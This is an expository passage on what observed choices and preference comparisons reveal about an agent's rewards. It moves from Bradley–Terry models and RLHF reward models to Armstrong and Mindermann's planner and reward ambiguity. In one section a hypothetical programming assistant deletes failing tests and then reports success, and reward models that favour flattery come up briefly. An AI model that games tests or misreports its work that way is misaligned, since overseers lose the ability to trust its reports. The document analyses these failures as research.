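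The gap in utility between two outcomes equals the logarithm of the odds that the agent chooses one over the other, so an observer can calculate the gap from how often the agent chooses each. Unlimited comparisons therefore identify the utilities up to an additive constant. They also fix the unit, since the model assumes a particular amount of randomness. The model can also be tested. If the agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2 and the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time.

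### Fragments, whole histories and lotteries

In a sequential task, people can compare parts of a history or complete histories. Suppose the observer asks the woman to compare one walk that stops at the café door with one step spent at home. The coffee-lover gets −1 from the walk and 0 from staying in, so she picks the walk 27 per cent of the time. The walker gets 1 from the walk and picks it 73 per cent of the time. A few dozen answers would tell the two women apart, which observing a million of their afternoons could not do.

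Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind, over all possible fragments, determine every reward except those for transitions that cannot happen (Theorem 3.8). They determine even the additive constant, because a fragment may be empty, and comparing a single step with an empty fragment shows how far the step's reward is above or below zero. The result assumes that the observer knows how noisy the answers are and that people can make sense of a comparison with an empty fragment.

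Comparisons of whole histories reveal less. Suppose every history starts at home. In one, the woman walks to the café in dry weather, drinks her coffee and goes home. In another, she sets out but rain sends her straight home. In both, she then stays in for good. The coffee-lover's returns are −1 + (0.5 × 5) = 1.5 and −1. The walker gets 1 from each, so comparing the two histories distinguishes her from the coffee-lover. But a fair-weather walker gets 1.5 from a walk that reaches the café, −1 from one that rain cuts short and nothing from coffee. Her returns match the coffee-lover's in every history that starts at home, so comparing these histories cannot distinguish the two.

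The coffee-lover and the fair-weather walker differ only by potential shaping. According to Theorem 3.9, noisy comparisons of whole histories cannot detect shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states, because it adds the same amount to every return. They also cannot determine the rewards for transitions the agent can never reach. If the woman could also start at the café, the potentials at home and at the café would have to be equal, and only a constant would remain free. Knowing the exact return of every whole history would hardly help, because shaping whose potential is zero at the start would still be undetectable (Theorem 3.7).

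These comparisons do remove S'-redistribution, the ambiguity about how reward depends on an action's result, because a history records the result. That makes them more useful than the woman's choices when conditions change. If the last street closes, every trip ends at home, as a rainy trip does now. The coffee-lover and the fair-weather walker both get −1 from such a trip, so the observer can forecast that either would go less often. He still can't tell which of them would like a coffee machine. He would also learn nothing about the two rooms with swapped buttons, because every press after the swap causes a transition that was impossible before it.

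All this assumes noisy answers. Here is how the data sources compare when some of them are free of error:

| Data | What remains free | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole histories | Shaping with potential 0 at the start; unreachable rewards | 3.7 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; unreachable rewards | 3.9 |
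| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions; at least the unit, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards | 3.10 |
| Error-free comparisons of whole histories | At least everything that noisy ones leave free, and the unit | 3.11 |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole histories | Exactly what noisy comparisons of whole histories leave free, and the unit | 3.12 |

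### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that never does. Suppose three histories have returns of 0, 1 and 10 for one agent, and 0, 9 and 10 for another. If neither agent makes mistakes, both always choose the third history over the second and the second over the first, so an observer can't tell them apart from these choices. An even gamble between the first and third histories has an expected return of 5 for both. The agent that values the second history at 1 would take the gamble, while the agent that values it at 9 would choose the second history. An observer who has to act for one of them under uncertainty therefore needs to know which one it is.

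Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agent with returns of 0, 1 and 10 prefers the worst history to the middle one 27 per cent of the time. The other agent does so about once in 8,100 comparisons. People mistake the worse outcome for the better one more often when the two are close in value, so the frequency of their mistakes measures the difference in value. Choices between lotteries also reveal this difference, even when the agent makes no mistakes, as in the example of the drinks at the café.

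When rewards add up, error-free comparisons of fragments can give partial information about spacing. If someone with a discount factor of 0.5 prefers two small rewards in a row to one large one, the large reward is less than one and a half times the small one. How much these comparisons narrow down the spacing depends on which fragments the environment allows, so Theorem 3.10 gives a range.

### When the noise takes another form

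The distances come from an assumed relation between the gap in utility and how often the rater makes mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise carry no information about distances. If a rater knows her own preferences perfectly but presses the wrong key one time in ten, her answers about three outcomes reveal only their order. An observer who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of 2.2 between each pair of neighbours. He might notice the error, because under that model the best outcome should beat the worst 98.8 per cent of the time, but it does so only 90 per cent of the time.

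Suppose instead that raters do make fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger, and that the same curve relates gap to error rate for every pair, but the observer has the wrong curve. Some of his conclusions are still safe. If raters choose the best of three outcomes over the middle one more reliably than the middle one over the worst, then the upper gap is larger whatever the curve, so an even gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle outcome. The curve matters only for gambles at other odds. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) goes further and trains policies by using comparisons to estimate which of two policies is better, without needing to know by how much.

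Even the choice about an even gamble becomes uncertain if some outcomes are noisier than others. A café customer compares water, tea and coffee on many days. Her liking for each drink varies from day to day along a bell curve, independently of the others. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Average utility of water, tea, coffee | Standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|
| Equally variable tastes | 0, 9, 20 | 7.1, 7.1, 7.1 |
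| Steady about coffee, moody about water | 0, 11, 20 | 9.6, 7.6, 3.0 |

Under either description she prefers tea to water 82 per cent of the time, coffee to tea 86 per cent and coffee to water 98 per cent. An even chance of coffee or water is worth 10, so a customer with equally variable tastes should give up her tea for it, while one who is moody about water should not. Comparing these three drinks, however many times, would not show which customer she is. Comparing more drinks might, since five drinks give ten probabilities and only eight unknown numbers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem only by fixing the noise in advance. It proposes giving each answer two extra labels, recording whether its worth exceeds each of two thresholds, and proves that these determine the average and variability of that worth.

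People comparing fragments may also judge how good the decisions in each one were, rather than its total reward. Researchers call this a judgement of *regret*. According to a result cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), an observer who mistakes such judgements for comparisons of total reward recovers each action's *advantage*, which is how far its value falls short of the best action's. For an optimal coffee-lover, setting out has an advantage of 0 and staying in has −0.71, and the walker's advantages are the same. So if the woman judges fragments by regret, her answers no longer distinguish the coffee-lover from the walker.

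### Answers to the same prompt

The largest use of preference learning is in training language models. People read a *prompt* (the text a user sends) and two possible answers, then choose the better answer. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually another language model with a scoring layer, so that the differences between its scores predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

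Because raters compare answers only within a prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then r(x,y) + f(x) predicts the same choices for any function f, since f(x) appears in both scores and cancels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that are weighted sums of features. Comparisons reveal nothing about the weight of any feature that both answers share, such as the length of the prompt.

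Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this ambiguity is harmless for the policy that developers usually aim for. The policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model π_ref. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The best policy is

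π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ), summed over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), which cancels. Take a prompt with two answers that the original model gives equally often. With rewards of 2 and 1 and λ = 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. With rewards of 102 and 101, it does exactly the same.

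This is potential shaping again, in a one-step task. The prompt is the starting state and f(x) is minus its potential. In Theorem 3.9 the potential had to be the same in every starting state because people could compare histories that began in different states. Here they can't compare across prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant.

### When scores have to mean the same everywhere

The constants matter when somebody compares scores across prompts or uses a score by itself. A developer might keep only the thousand best answers from a large pool of prompts, or block any answer that scores below zero. *Poolwise* (2026) tested eighteen ways of subtracting a different offset for each of 378 prompts and confirmed that none changed the order of answers within any prompt. Such offsets can still change the order across the pool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises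 that scores need to be converted into probabilities before they are used to route requests or screen for safety.

The constant also affects the trained policy when the reward is transformed nonlinearly. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each reward r by log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)), so that further improvements to an already good answer count for less. Rewards of 2 and 1 become −0.13 and −0.31, a gap of 0.19. If we first subtract 3 from both rewards, which changes none of the comparisons, the gap becomes 0.81, and the trained policy will favour the better answer much more strongly. The paper therefore subtracts the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying the transformation.

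Raw scores can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and found that their scores for the same answer had variances between 3 and 14. Some of this variance may be real disagreement, but some may arise only because each model adds a different constant to all its scores for a prompt, which doesn't change which answer it prefers. Comparing the differences between scores within a prompt would show how much of the disagreement is real, because the constants cancel.

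*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows how to separate the two in an audit of bias. It scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned, and found higher scores under white and male prompts. Comparisons within a prompt can't reveal this difference, and by itself it would not change what a policy learns to say. But the audit also grouped the answers by the prompt they were written for. Moving from the black to the white version of the prompt raised the scores of answers to white prompts by 0.331 on average, and of answers to black prompts by only 0.153. As long as both averages cover the same pairs of prompts, a constant added to every score under a prompt would change both equally, so it can't explain the difference of 0.178. The reward model therefore favours answers tailored to the demographic group, and a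 policy trained on it would learn to tailor them.

Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons improved the reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar.

### Answers outside the data

Even within a prompt, comparisons constrain the reward only for the answers people compare and any others linked to them by a further assumption. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one. A reward for quality and a reward for length then fit the data equally well, but a policy that maximises length will write without end. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe this failure and a similar one in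 which reward models score flattery highly. They try to split a reward model's internal representation into a part that bears on quality and a part that doesn't, and report that this improves both the model's accuracy and the policies trained with it. Such a method still needs either some comparisons in which the better answer isn't the longer one, or an assumption about whether quality or length matters.

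High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule this out. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models agree with human annotators 94 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84 per cent on its successor. But during training, the reward model scores the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if these answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. As the policy's score improves, its answers may move further from any that raters have seen.

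Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, produced a clear case of two reward models that agree on the training answers and disagree elsewhere. Their *explicit* reward models put a scoring layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the answer. Their *implicit* ones used a consequence of the policy formula above. Solving it for the reward gives

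r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and we can drop it. The rest is a reward model built only from the probabilities that a language model assigns to words.

The prompts asked whether the model agreed with some statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, and labelled agreement as the preferred response. They trained both kinds of reward model with the same data and the same Bradley–Terry objective, starting from four small language models and repeating each run three times. They then tested them on the original answers and on paraphrases:

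| Answers and prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, training or new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned nearly the reverse of the intended preference for any wording outside the data. Razin and colleagues trace this to the models' dependence on particular words. Training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning. More comparisons of the eight original answers would not have exposed the difference between the two kinds of model, because both already ranked every pair correctly.

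Real training data contain far more than eight handwritten answers. In further experiments with an ordinary preference dataset, the implicit models again tended to do worse on paraphrased and translated answers, but they did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code. So neither design is right in general about answers outside the data.

The choice of starting language model can matter as much as the design. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model from Meta's Llama and another from Google's Gemma, with identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. During training, they had each reward model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement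 higher than the Gemma version did, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then remained until the end.

Part of this gap came from a shortage of data. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both. Reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. Such reward models can perform similarly on RewardBench, so a developer who chose between them by benchmark score might not notice that their values differed.

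### Raters who differ

A reward model usually pools the answers of many raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each rater as having her own reward function, and describes the usual procedure as fitting a single function to the whole population's choice probabilities. Suppose 73 per cent of raters choose answer A over answer B. The Bradley–Terry model then sets A's reward 1 higher than B's. Everyone might slightly prefer A and sometimes pick B on a whim, or 73 per cent might always want A and the rest always want B. If each rater sees the pair only once, these two populations produce the same data. A developer should give everyone A in the first case, but in the second she would do better to find out which kind of user is asking.

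Pooling also hides how much people care. Let 60 per cent of raters prefer A by 5 and 40 per cent prefer B by 5. They choose A 59.9 per cent of the time overall, and on average A is better by 1. If the minority prefers B by 20 instead, the raters still choose A 59.6 per cent of the time, because people who were already nearly certain can't become much more so. But now B is better by 5 on average. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons gives A a lead of about 0.4 in both cases. (These averages assume that one rater's unit of utility is worth the same as another's, which comparisons don't establish.)

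The harm falls mainly on minorities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately overall and still fail systematically for a small group of raters, and it cautions against treating every disagreement as random noise. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models, across a range of preferences, on answers that differed in style but not in correctness. The best model picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time from a pair and 49 per cent from a larger set. The result doesn't show whether better data would have helped. Asking the same rater the same question several times would distinguish people who waver from people who disagree with each other, but only if the dataset records who gave each answer.

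### Raters who see only part of what happened

Suppose a programming assistant reports that all the tests pass. In 80 per cent of cases it has fixed the program, and in the other 20 per cent it has deleted the tests that failed. The rater sees only the report. If she knows these rates, she will judge the report by its average worth. Her comparisons between the report and outcomes she can see in full may reveal that this average is 6.

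Utilities of 10 for a repair and −10 for a deletion would explain her answers, since (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6. Utilities of 7.5 and 0, or of 5 and 10, would also explain them, although the last pair makes deletion better than repair. This ambiguity has the same form as S'-redistribution, except that the average is over events the rater cannot see.

A reward model that is also given only the report will score it 6 whether the assistant repaired the program or deleted the tests. If deletion is easier, training will make it more common, and 6 will no longer be the correct average. Once the assistant deletes tests in 70 per cent of cases, a rater with a utility of 10 for a repair and −10 for a deletion should value the report at −4, but the reward model will still score it 6.

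More comparisons of the same reports would only measure the original average more precisely. Showing raters the assistant's full record for some of the tasks would separate repairs from deletions. A few direct questions about the two cases would also separate them, but only if somebody has thought of deletion as a possibility. A rater who has never heard of an assistant deleting tests will value the report at 10 and give exactly the same answers as a rater who knows about the deletions and doesn't mind them.

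## When the agent's rationality and beliefs are also unknown

An agent's choices, like a rater's answers, depend on what she believes as well as what she wants. In most of the examples so far, the observer has known the agent's beliefs and her planner, the procedure that turns her reward function into a policy. If he knows neither, many more utility functions fit her behaviour.

### Trading beliefs against utilities

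Suppose the woman from the café can take one of two bets on tomorrow's weather, one that pays £3 if it rains and one that pays £5 if it stays dry. She takes the rain bet. Perhaps she thinks rain is as likely as not, but values money twice as much on a wet day because she will need a taxi. The rain bet is then worth 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to her and the dry bet 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Or perhaps she values money the same in any weather and thinks rain is twice as likely as a dry day. Then the rain bet is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 and the dry bet 1/3 × 5 = 1.67.

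No other bet on the weather would show which description is right. A bet that pays x in the rain and y in the dry is worth x + y/2 under the first description and 2x/3 + y/3 under the second. The second value is always two-thirds of the first, so both descriptions rank all such bets the same way.

The same trade works for any number of states. A bet's expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. An observer can therefore replace the agent's probabilities p(s) with any q(s) that gives positive probability to every state she thinks possible, as long as he also multiplies her utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* if the same prize can be worth more in one state than in another. Savage's theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices by assuming that each prize is equally valuable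 in every state. Chambers and colleagues' result that an analyst can recover an agent's beliefs from her choices between gambles relies on the same assumption.

The ambiguity matters to a friend who bets on the woman's behalf. If the chance of rain is really one half, he should take the £3 bet if she needs a taxi, but the £5 bet if she overestimates the chance of rain, because the £5 bet is then worth 2.5 to her and the £3 bet only 1.5.

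New evidence about the weather may not help us tell the two women apart. Suppose both see a barometer reading that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 4:1 for the first woman, and from 2:1 to 8:1 for the second. The first still values money twice as much in the rain, so the two still agree about every bet. They would disagree only if something led them to the same probability of rain, such as a forecaster they both trusted completely.

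In sequential tasks, researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the results of her actions match the true transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the café task, suppose an observer knows that the walk lowers the woman's utility by 1, and sees her set out 64 per cent of the time. If she knows that her chance of reaching the café is 0.8, coffee must be worth 5 to her. If she thinks the chance is only 0.5, the same behaviour implies that coffee is worth about 7.4, and if she never expects rain, about 4.2.

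### When any behaviour maximises expected utility

If an observer knows nothing about an agent's payoffs or beliefs, he cannot use the assumption that she maximises expected utility to predict what she will do. Zambrano (2004) illustrates this in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* with someone who decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. An analyst sees the weather and whether she carries the umbrella, and wants to explain her choices.

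The analyst can always assign her a utility of 1 for having the umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the sun, and 0 otherwise. He then supposes that she expects rain with probability 3/4 on each day she carries it, and sun with probability 3/4 on each day she leaves it at home. Each of her choices then has an expected utility of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the alternative. This works even if she carries the umbrella on every sunny day and on no rainy one, because the beliefs the analyst assigns her need not match the weather.

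Zambrano proves that these daily beliefs can all come from a single prior over infinite sequences of weather, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The theorem covers any sequence of actions, provided there are at least two possible actions and at least as many possible conditions of the environment.

Limiting what she can believe doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the analyst knows that she treats the order of the days as irrelevant, so that her forecast settles at the long-run frequency of rain, say 30 per cent. He can then assign her a utility of 1 for carrying the umbrella in the rain, 0.3 for carrying it in the sun, 0.3 for leaving it at home in the rain and 0.6 for leaving it at home in the sun. Both actions have an expected utility of 0.51, so anything she does is optimal.

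This second explanation fails if the analyst also knows that she began with an open mind about the frequency of rain and learned it from experience. She would stay indifferent whatever she learned only if her utilities changed with the true frequency, which a fixed utility function does not allow. Zambrano concludes that the theory becomes testable when combined with other assumptions. For example, if the analyst knows the agent's preferences, the theory rules out actions that are worse than some alternative whatever happens. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2000 that to refute the theory, an analyst must see the agent choose from at least two sets of options while her beliefs stay the same.

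### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In the umbrella example, we assumed that the carrier chose the best action given her own beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption too. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). Her reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it represents all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows both the policy and the environment perfectly, so lack of data is not an obstacle.

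"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. So even knowing exactly what a person does in every state doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three explanations fit any policy. Each pairs a reward function with a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. In the first, the person wants nothing, and her planner produces the same policy whatever the reward function. In the second, every action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has 0, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, every action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has 0, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate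 reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*.

Any compatible pair also has a compatible negative. They define −p as the planner that does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. Given −R, it therefore does what p would do with R, and the two minus signs cancel. Here are five accounts of a woman who sets out for the café every time she is at home. (Dividing the largest rewards by 5 would bring them within the limits.)

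| How she chooses | Stay in | Set out | Drink up and go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| The same action whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The top row describes the coffee-lover, and the bottom row describes her negative, a woman who likes the walk, hates coffee and always does what is worst for herself. A helper who believed the top row would buy her a coffee machine, but one who believed the bottom row would keep her away from coffee.

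Closing the last street before the café distinguished the coffee-lover from the walker, but not from her negative, who has the opposite utilities and picks whatever is worse. With no coffee at the end of the walk, the coffee-lover stays in because 0 is better than −1. Her negative gets 0 from staying in and 1 from walking, and also stays in because 0 is worse than 1. The two behave the same way in every environment, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat this ambiguity as a different kind from those that observers can reduce by watching an optimal agent in enough environments.

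### Half of the largest possible regret

A helper can't find a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. A policy's *regret* under a reward function is the best policy's return minus its own. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

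We can see why by taking a reward function R with the largest possible gap, M, between the returns of the best and worst policies. The helper's regret under R is the distance from his policy's return to the best return. Under −R, the best and worst policies change places, so his regret is the distance from that same return to the worst one. These two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

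Suppose the helper must buy the woman either the coffee machine or the walking boots, and she could value each at anything from −1 to 1. His largest possible regret is 2, if he buys a present worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is never more than 1, and no other way of choosing has a better worst case. He can expect to do much better than this worst case if he has good reason to think that few people hate what they seek out, but he can't get that reason from her policy.

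### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists can apply Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest. An observer can turn this advice into a prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the hypothesis. A planner that happens to produce exactly one woman's habits might seem too contrived to have a high probability under this prior.

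Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is a million bits long. We can turn it into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which makes it barely longer. We can then build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy". If all these added instructions take 100 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits. Similarly, a pair and its negative differ by only a few instructions. If the planner maximises returns, replacing "max" with "min" and changing the signs of the rewards may be enough to turn one into the other.

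The 100-bit figure depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single digit 0 stands for the right planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of digits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, negating both, and wrapping a policy in a planner that ignores its input. Ordinary programming languages can do this, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

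The proof also leaves open whether the degenerate pairs, though nearly as simple as the shortest compatible pair, are more probable than the sensible one. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a pair that is 100 bits longer than another is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. If the sensible account of the woman were the shortest, the prior could still favour it enormously over the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the shortest compatible pair, which they present as a conjecture. By "sensible" (their word is again "reasonable") they mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational.

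One kind of evidence they give for it is how much detail an account of human bias has to include. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of this effect for each product and person. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the policy already contains those numbers, and the question is whether the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks.

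Anyone who splits an agent's policy into aims and errors must take a position on what counts as rational, and two people who know the same policy could take different positions. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle over choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they regard as evidence, though not proof, that no such theory exists.

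The parts of the argument therefore have different standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits the policy, given some planner | Proved |
| Any policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret | Proved, if the reward could be anything |
| Three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for languages that express the basic operations briefly |
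| The negative of the sensible pair is about as simple as the sensible pair | Proved for the same languages |
| The sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair | Conjectured |

If the conjecture is false, simplicity might exclude the degenerate pairs. But the sensible pair and its negative would both remain, and the odds between them would depend on a few bits that vary between languages.

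### Objections and replies

A preference for simple laws has worked well in physics, which may seem to count against the argument, because physicists face a similar ambiguity. They divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, but they could instead write the whole history into the laws and leave the starting conditions blank. However, physicists can start many experiments in different ways and check that the same laws hold in all of them. Watching the woman in different environments provides no such check on a pair and its negative, since both predict the same behaviour in each environment.

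Some people have suggested a measure of simplicity that counts running time as well as program length. It would penalise the planner that looks for the highest immediate reward when the reward is "1 for whatever the policy does", because that planner has to run the policy once for every possible action. But the planner that ignores the reward runs the policy only once, so it avoids this penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann also show how the other two degenerate pairs can avoid it, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward and recognise the policy inside it.

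Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still admit a pair whose planner ignores the reward in half of the states and follows the highest immediate reward in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that every measure of simplicity must fail, but nobody has given a reason to expect the planner and reward in a sensible pair to be similarly complex, apart from wanting to avoid their result.

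The most obvious objection is that people constantly work out one another's aims, and often agree. Nobody who sees a man slip on ice concludes that he wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that people don't systematically do what they least want, which is enough to rule out the negative of the coffee-lover's utility function.

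Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is apt if "what is" means only the person's policy, but other facts might still support a normative assumption. For instance, an observer might argue that apparent biases were good solutions for creatures with limited time and memory in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

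An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, but she calls in both cases because her beliefs differ too.

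If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to distinguish two versions of her. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But we would also need to know what the program's variables stand for, and we don't know this for the variables in a human brain.

### Learning the planner from known goals

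Researchers can also study how people pursue known goals. If a chess player is trying to win, her moves show what kinds of mistakes she makes, and an observer can allow for similar mistakes when inferring what she wants elsewhere. This rules out a planner that always does the worst thing, provided the player uses the same kind of planner in both settings. But Armstrong and Mindermann's framework allows a planner that is sensible when the reward is winning at chess and perverse when the reward is coffee. The assumption that her habits of thought carry over from chess to coffee is therefore also normative, though most people would grant it.

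*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this approach on simulated agents with five kinds of bias. It compared methods that assumed an optimal or a noisily rational agent with two methods that learned the planner from data, one of which had access to the true rewards for some tasks. It scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward function. Both learning methods did better overall than the methods that assumed a planner, but knowing some of the rewards did not always help.

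Assuming optimality sometimes did well in these experiments. The paper suggests this is because an observer can find the place with the best reward without understanding the agent's bias, if the agent eventually gets there. Skalse and Abate describe the overall result less favourably, as evidence that learning the planner and the reward in two steps has significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar attempt, in which the planner starts noisily rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent, and call it "a promising first try". Starting from noisy rationality already favours the coffee-lover over her negative.

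### How much a slightly wrong planner costs

An observer who can't learn the planner has to assume one, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred reward function can then be from the true one. To ignore differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, they replace each reward function with a standard version. They take the function with the smallest norm among all those that differ from the original by potential shaping or S'-redistribution, and rescale it to norm 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the distance between their standard versions. It is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

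If the observer assumes a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent, an error in that assumption is tolerable exactly when the agent's true planner does what the assumed planner would do with some reward function within the permitted distance of the true one. Assuming that agents are fully optimal can't meet any strict standard, because even when the assumption is correct, it leaves the ranking of policies ambiguous.

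Assuming the wrong amount of randomness in the agent's behaviour is a common error, but it is harmless by this measure. Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who makes this error still ranks all policies correctly, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

Errors in the discount factor can do much more damage. Consider the soft-optimal agent with two buttons, whose left button switches rooms and whose right button keeps her where she is. Her discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1, but the observer thinks her discount factor is 0.91. He uses the formula of Cao and colleagues and happens to choose values of 0 for room X and 100 for room Y:

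| Room and button | Reward inferred with 0.91 |
|---|---|
| X, left | −91.34 |
| X, right | −1.24 |
| Y, left | 98.76 |
| Y, right | 8.66 |

These rewards would explain her behaviour perfectly if her discount factor were 0.91. If the observer then learns that it is 0.9, and trains a machine with the corrected figure but the old rewards, the machine will settle in X, while the agent goes to Y and mostly stays there. For the machine, starting from Y, staying for ever is worth 86.6 and moving to X for good is worth 87.6. From X, going to Y is worth −12.5 and staying is worth −12.4.

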